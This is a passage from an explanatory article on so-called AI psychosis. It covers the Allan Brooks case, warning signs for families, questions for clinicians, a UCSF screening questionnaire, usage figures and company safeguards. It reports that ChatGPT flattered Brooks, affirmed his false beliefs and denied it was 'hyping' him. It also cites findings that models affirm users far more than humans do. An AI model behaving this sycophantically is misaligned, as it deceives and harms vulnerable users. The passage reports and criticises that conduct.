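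This case fits "trigger" if the chatbot is counted as one of several, and "exacerbation" if the sleepless nights had already started the episode, but it does not fit "sole cause". Without the logs and the medical history, a reporter might have written that ChatGPT made a healthy professional psychotic. Pierre and colleagues list other details that such accounts can miss, such as caffeine, cannabis, recent trauma and a long-standing belief in the paranormal.

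### Allan Brooks

The Canadian broadcaster CBC paired its September 2025 interview with Sakata with the story of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in the Toronto area. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, Brooks, then 47, had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, or more than 14 hours a day.

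Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began in May 2025 with a question about pi. ChatGPT was soon telling him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had not finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recounts coming to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens and that ChatGPT had become sentient. He phoned authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them, and began to have doubts when nobody responded. He then took the claims to Google's chatbot Gemini, which eventually told him that they were impossible, and ChatGPT said that none of it was real.

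Other organizations have described Brooks's experience as psychosis or something close to it. CBC titled a later program *How ChatGPT drove this man to psychosis* (CBC, 2025), presenting psychosis as his diagnosis and ChatGPT as the cause. The BC Schizophrenia Society (2026) called it "a full delusional episode". Brooks did hold false and grandiose beliefs, acted on them and suffered badly afterward, with suicidal thoughts. Michigan Public reported that he was in therapy but mentioned no diagnosis.

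A delusion, however, is a belief held despite contrary evidence, and Brooks kept looking for such evidence. He says he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he was delusional. Jutla and colleagues quote one of its answers, "I'm not hyping you up". When another chatbot finally contradicted ChatGPT, he changed his mind. Delusions do not usually give way so readily, and can take up to six months to weaken even with medication. In Sakata's theory, the "update" step seems to have worked once Brooks received an honest answer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who analyzed the conversation, told Fortune (2025) that he sympathized with anyone the model had confused or led astray, a description that would make Brooks more misled than ill.

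In the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use, delusional disorder requires delusions that last at least a month, so Brooks's three weeks would not qualify for the name MacCabe proposed. Brief psychotic disorder covers episodes of between a day and a month, but it would apply only if his beliefs were delusions. Without an examination from the time, the evidence supports little more than that he held a false belief for three weeks and that a chatbot sustained it.

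The case is awkward for Sakata whether or not Brooks was psychotic. If he was not, it shows that a chatbot can do serious harm without psychosis, which a count of hospital patients would miss. If he was, Sakata's claim that people "come in with vulnerabilities" implies that Brooks had one, but nobody has identified it. Spending more than 14 hours a day with a chatbot leaves little time for sleep, but lack of sleep would then be a result of the conversation, not a prior vulnerability. If a hidden predisposition can always be assumed, no case could count against the claim. To test it, researchers would have to name the vulnerabilities in advance and check whether they are more common among heavy users who become psychotic than among those who stay well.

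## Warning signs and advice to families, clinicians and companies

### Families

Nobody can yet predict which heavy chatbot users will become psychotic, so relatives have to rely on noticing changes in the person. On the talk show TBPN in August 2025, Sakata advised families to watch for emerging paranoia and disordered thinking, according to a paraphrase in TBPN Digest. Paranoia is an unfounded belief that other people mean harm. Disordered thinking usually shows in speech, when someone jumps between ideas too quickly for a listener to follow. Both are symptoms of psychosis, so a person who shows them may already be ill. They are good reasons to get help at once, but they may appear too late to serve as an early warning about chatbot use.

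Sakata also told Mashable that isolation, loneliness and very long conversations with a chatbot are risk factors. Relatives may notice these sooner than warning signs, but they are much less specific to psychosis, since people can be lonely and talk to a chatbot for hours without losing touch with reality.

The Mashable article separately lists seven signs, including not eating or going to work, new or grandiose beliefs, lack of sleep, disconnection from others and a wish to harm oneself or others. Ruiz did not say who supplied the list, and she had also interviewed Darlene King and Etienne Brisson for the article. The AHCJ glossary reprints the list as "symptoms" directly above a paragraph about Sakata, so readers could easily assume he supplied it. One item, "actively agreeing with potential delusions", describes a chatbot's behavior better than a patient's.

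Other experts also named warning signs. *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025), an explainer for TIME, quoted Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, who looks for growing obsession with fringe ideologies and excessive time spent with any AI system. Jon Kole, medical director of the meditation app Headspace, told the Washington Post, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that it is time to seek help when someone fervently promotes a very unlikely idea that is consuming their time and pulling them away. Stephan Taylor, chair of psychiatry at Michigan, worries about people who avoid others or fall behind on school, work or chores, according to the University of Michigan Medical School. Medscape adds reluctance to discuss AI use and a belief that the chatbot is sentient. It drew those signs from Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University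 of California, Irvine, and other proposals, and did not attribute them to Sakata.

Withdrawal from other people comes up in most of these accounts. Depression or drug use can cause it too, but a family does not need to know the cause before asking a doctor to examine the person.

Sakata's main advice on TBPN was to keep up human relationships, which he regards as the primary safety net for mental health. This follows from his theory, because a friend can express the doubt that an agreeable chatbot leaves out. David Cooper, who directs the nonprofit Therapists in Tech, also told the Post that conversations with real people can interrupt delusional thinking. He advised relatives to be compassionate, avoid confrontation and gently point out where the belief differs from reality. This may work with someone who is only half convinced, but it probably won't dislodge a fixed delusion. In that case,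 a relative can help more by getting the person to a doctor.

Sakata urged Mashable's readers to seek help as soon as possible from a primary care physician, a psychiatrist, a crisis line or a trusted friend. People who enter specialized psychosis care sooner tend to respond better to treatment, according to the Michigan article. When someone's safety is at immediate risk, he advised calling 911, the US emergency number, or 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Worried relatives can also call or text 988 themselves.

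For people who have already had an episode, he recommends a system for monitoring their AI use and a plan for getting help if a chatbot revives the delusions. The psychiatrists in TIME went further and advised people in a crisis to stop using the chatbot. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, warned that stopping can hurt like a breakup. Monitoring is easier to accept, especially for someone who needs a chatbot at work, but it should involve another person because the patient may not notice when the plan is needed. James MacCabe told Hart that people who develop delusions think the delusions are reality.

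### Clinicians

Sakata told Slow Boring that clinicians should ask patients about their use of AI "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep". He chose those two because research shows that drinking, alcohol withdrawal and disrupted sleep can all worsen psychosis, and he thinks chatbots also worsen it.

The comparison has other merits. Doctors routinely ask about alcohol and sleep without implying that anything is wrong, and they ask how much because they learn little from a yes or no. Asking about poor sleep or chatbot use is also useful before they know whether it is a cause or a symptom. But doctors have guidelines on how much drinking is risky and how much sleep an adult needs, while nobody knows how many hours with a chatbot are too many.

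In that interview Sakata did not say exactly what clinicians should ask. Medscape suggests, "Have you been using chatbots for mental health or emotional concerns?" That question is too narrow for some of the patients he described. One had a conversation about quantum mechanics that turned into "something almost religious", and could honestly have answered no, as could Allan Brooks, who started with a question about pi.

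A doctor asking a fuller set of questions would cover how many hours a day the patient uses a chatbot, whether they use it at night, what they discuss with it and whether they believe it is conscious. The doctor would also ask whether the heavy use began before or after other changes, such as poor sleep, and could ask to see the conversations. A clinical guide, *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, recommends finding out what the patient wants from the tool and whether it supplements or replaces professional care.

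The answers could help establish when the episode began. Transcripts could also show whether a patient had rejected good evidence against a belief, as a person with a delusion does, or had never seen any. No diagnosis of AI psychosis exists, and the doctor would still have to check for drugs, mania and physical illness.

King told Mashable that there is no specific treatment for psychosis related to AI use. Sakata mentioned a type of cognitive behavioral therapy that helps patients reframe their delusions and, in severe cases, antipsychotics and mood stabilizers. Doctors already use all of these for other psychoses, but they could add limits on chatbot use. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report*, a podcast episode based on Preda's work, recommends first ensuring safety, assessing the patient and pausing harmful AI exposure. A patient and doctor might also agree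 that the patient won't use chatbots late at night.

The case of Ms. A shows why clinicians should also ask about chatbot use at follow-up visits. Pierre and colleagues reported that her relapse followed both changes to her medication and continued immersive chatbot use. A doctor who asked only about the medication would have missed the chatbot use. Preda acknowledged in 2025 that there appeared to be no relevant clinical guidelines and only limited evidence for any recommendation.

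Experts differ on which patients clinicians should ask about chatbot use. Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told TIME that clinicians should ask people with a history of psychosis or related conditions, to help prevent relapse. He said that such conversations were still rare and that some colleagues dismissed the idea as scaremongering. Taylor already asks his own patients, who see him for psychosis care.

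Pollak's approach focuses on people at the highest known risk, but it would miss anyone who has not yet been psychotic. Psychiatric News reported that most of Vanderbilt's patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode. Sakata's broader proposal might reach some such patients earlier, though doctors would have to ask many people to find each case. Routine questions would also help fill the gap in medical records that Lee noted.

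By 2026 the broader approach had more support. Sarma and Joseph Pierre, a psychiatry professor at UCSF, told López González that health care providers should ask about chatbots and that patients should bring them up themselves. Sarma added that patients sometimes fear being judged. In *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, Saba and Weeks (2026) recommended ways to help patients navigate AI. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* quoted their view that conversations about patients' AI use "are essential" and receive less attention than clinicians' own use of AI.

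The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), from its September magazine, covers psychologists pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users. It uses the phrase "AI-induced psychological harm", which implies that AI causes the harm, whereas Sarma's preferred term leaves the cause open.

### UCSF's screening questionnaire

Sarma's group at UCSF is turning the conversation into a questionnaire. He told UCSF Magazine that it starts from the warning signs psychiatrists use for gambling disorder and internet gaming disorder. Patients answer whether they are honest with others about what they do, whether it affects their work or school, and whether they have tried to stop and failed. The group has added three factors that may be specific to chatbots:

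- **Functional dependence:** the person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot.
- **Relational dependence:** the person prefers the chatbot's company to that of family or friends, or feels that it understands them better than anyone else.
- **AI literacy:** the person believes AI over human experts, or thinks that the chatbot has real feelings or consciousness.

Sarma says none of these is necessarily a problem on its own, but the combination may be concerning. For example, a programmer who cannot work without a chatbot may be well.

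The questionnaire was still in development in fall 2026, and the magazine reported no validation. To validate it, researchers would have to give it to a large and varied group, have clinicians assess the same people without seeing the scores, check how often the scores and assessments agreed, and then repeat the study elsewhere.

Even a validated version would measure problematic chatbot use rather than psychosis. It might well have missed Ms. A before her first episode. She understood how language models work, and she became ill so soon after she began using a chatbot that she had hardly had time to become dependent on it or try to stop. Sakata's simpler question about recent use would have been more likely to identify her.

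### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Sakata supported his call for action with estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for comfort. He told Slow Boring that 15 to 40 percent of users do so for emotional or coping reasons, and on TBPN he reportedly said that about 30 percent of Claude users rely on it for emotional support. These are shares of users, so they cannot be compared directly with the finding in Anthropic's June 2025 report, cited by the Washington Post, that only 3 percent of conversations with Claude were emotional or therapeutic.

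| Figure | Share of what | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 15–40% | Chatbot users | Sakata's estimate in Slow Boring |
| About 30% | Claude users | A figure Sakata cited, according to TBPN Digest |
| 3% | Conversations with Claude | Anthropic, June 2025 |
| About 10% | Americans | Pew survey, 2026 |
| 22% | Americans aged 18 to 21 | RAND data on mental health advice |

Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month. If 30 of them each have two conversations seeking emotional support, then 30 percent of the users have sought it, but in only 60 of the 2,000 conversations, or 3 percent. Those 60 conversations could also come from three people who talk about nothing else, or from 60 people who each have one. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with Sakata's figures but does not confirm them.

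The Pew survey is a better check because it counted people. A podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute reported that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that about 10 percent of Americans use them for advice or emotional support. If both numbers refer to adults, roughly one user in five does so, which is near the lower end of Sakata's range. "Advice" could include help choosing a car, so the share who want emotional support may be smaller. The figure for Claude remains unsupported. TBPN Digest gives no source for it, and "rely on" suggests more than an occasional conversation.

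A count of conversations can also understate the kind of use that worries Sakata most. Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to 7,000 prompts, according to *The human face of 'AI psychosis'*, the episode of CBC's White Coat, Black Art that featured both men. If those prompts were all in one thread, they would count as one conversation, the same as a single question. The conversation might not count as emotional at all, since it began with mathematics.

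### Companies

Sakata wants governments to regulate AI and developers to add guardrails. "We don't ban cars because of crashes," he told Slow Boring. "We add seat belts." He made the same comparison on TBPN, saying that seat belts and drunk-driving laws came after people understood how accidents happened. Engineers can test a seat belt in a crash and count the deaths it prevents, but nobody has shown that a particular chatbot safeguard prevents psychotic episodes.

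Hart found experts who thought formal regulation might be premature. But by December 2025, Utah, Illinois, Nevada and California had advanced laws that included limits on AI-driven therapy and protections related to suicide risk and young users, Medscape reported. A limit on AI therapy would do little for someone like Brooks, who was not looking for therapy. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and signaled challenges to state rules, but did not automatically cancel existing laws.

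Sakata's most specific technical proposal, according to TBPN Digest, is for a second AI system to monitor conversations, flag users who are thousands of prompts into an increasingly incoherent exchange, and intervene with a reality check. A separate system makes sense because the chatbot in the conversation may have drifted along with the user. The monitor would probably have flagged Brooks on length alone. But Sakata's own patients exchanged hundreds of messages, according to Medscape, so a threshold in the thousands could miss many of them.

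A lower threshold would flag more people who are well, such as novelists and players of long role-playing games. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in November 2025, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would flag 800,000 people a week. Sarma hopes that the chat-log study will identify markers of an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or, for children, alert parents. "We need data to establish those decision points," he said.

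OpenAI already looks for such markers. In October 2025 it estimated that about 560,000 users a week, or about 0.07 percent, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 1.2 million showed signs of potential suicide planning. Becker's Behavioral Health gives the 0.07 percent figure as monthly, but Medscape and the Michigan article describe the data as weekly. John Torous cautioned that automated pattern recognition is not a diagnosis and that the true frequency could be higher. The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

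Sakata also wants products to direct people in distress to human therapists or social activities rather than to more chatbot use. He bases this on his advisory work for Sunflower Sober, whose developers know that users want help with addiction. He concedes that this is harder with a general chatbot, whose users may want anything. In August 2025 Anthropic began working with ThroughLine, which provides crisis support infrastructure, and Meta said it tries to show helpline details when users appear to write about suicide. Helpline links are only part of what Sakata proposes, and Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told the Post that a "wall of resources" can overwhelm someone in a crisis and that few people follow it up.

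Sakata said on CBC that the sycophancy built into language models needs to change before it does more harm. Medscape cited a study in which 11 popular models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did. In August 2025, Anthropic revised its guidelines for Claude, instructing it to identify problematic interactions earlier and avoid reinforcing dangerous patterns. OpenAI promised that month to develop tools for detecting distress and to change how ChatGPT responds to "high-stakes personal decisions". After users complained about GPT-5, the company also said it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", which doesn't prevent it from disagreeing with users.

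In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and said it was now better at recognizing distress and guiding people toward real-world help. A new Global Physician Network helped test the responses. Torous's team and the National Alliance on Mental Illness have built MindBench.ai, a public platform that evaluates how AI systems handle common mental health scenarios, including whether they are too agreeable. Such tests can show whether a new model challenges delusional statements more often than an old one, but finding out whether fewer users become seriously ill would require following real patients.

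Researchers have also proposed letting patients set their own safeguards. Ricardo Twumasi, a lecturer in psychosis studies at King's College London, suggested a "digital advance directive" in which people choose limits for a chatbot while they are well. Managed Healthcare Executive described a similar plan, which a patient would ideally write with a clinician. It would list themes from earlier delusions and early warning signs, and allow the chatbot to intervene gently if they returned. This could make Sakata's relapse plan part of the product. Such a plan would help only people who already know they are at risk, so those in a first episode would still depend on the general safeguards.
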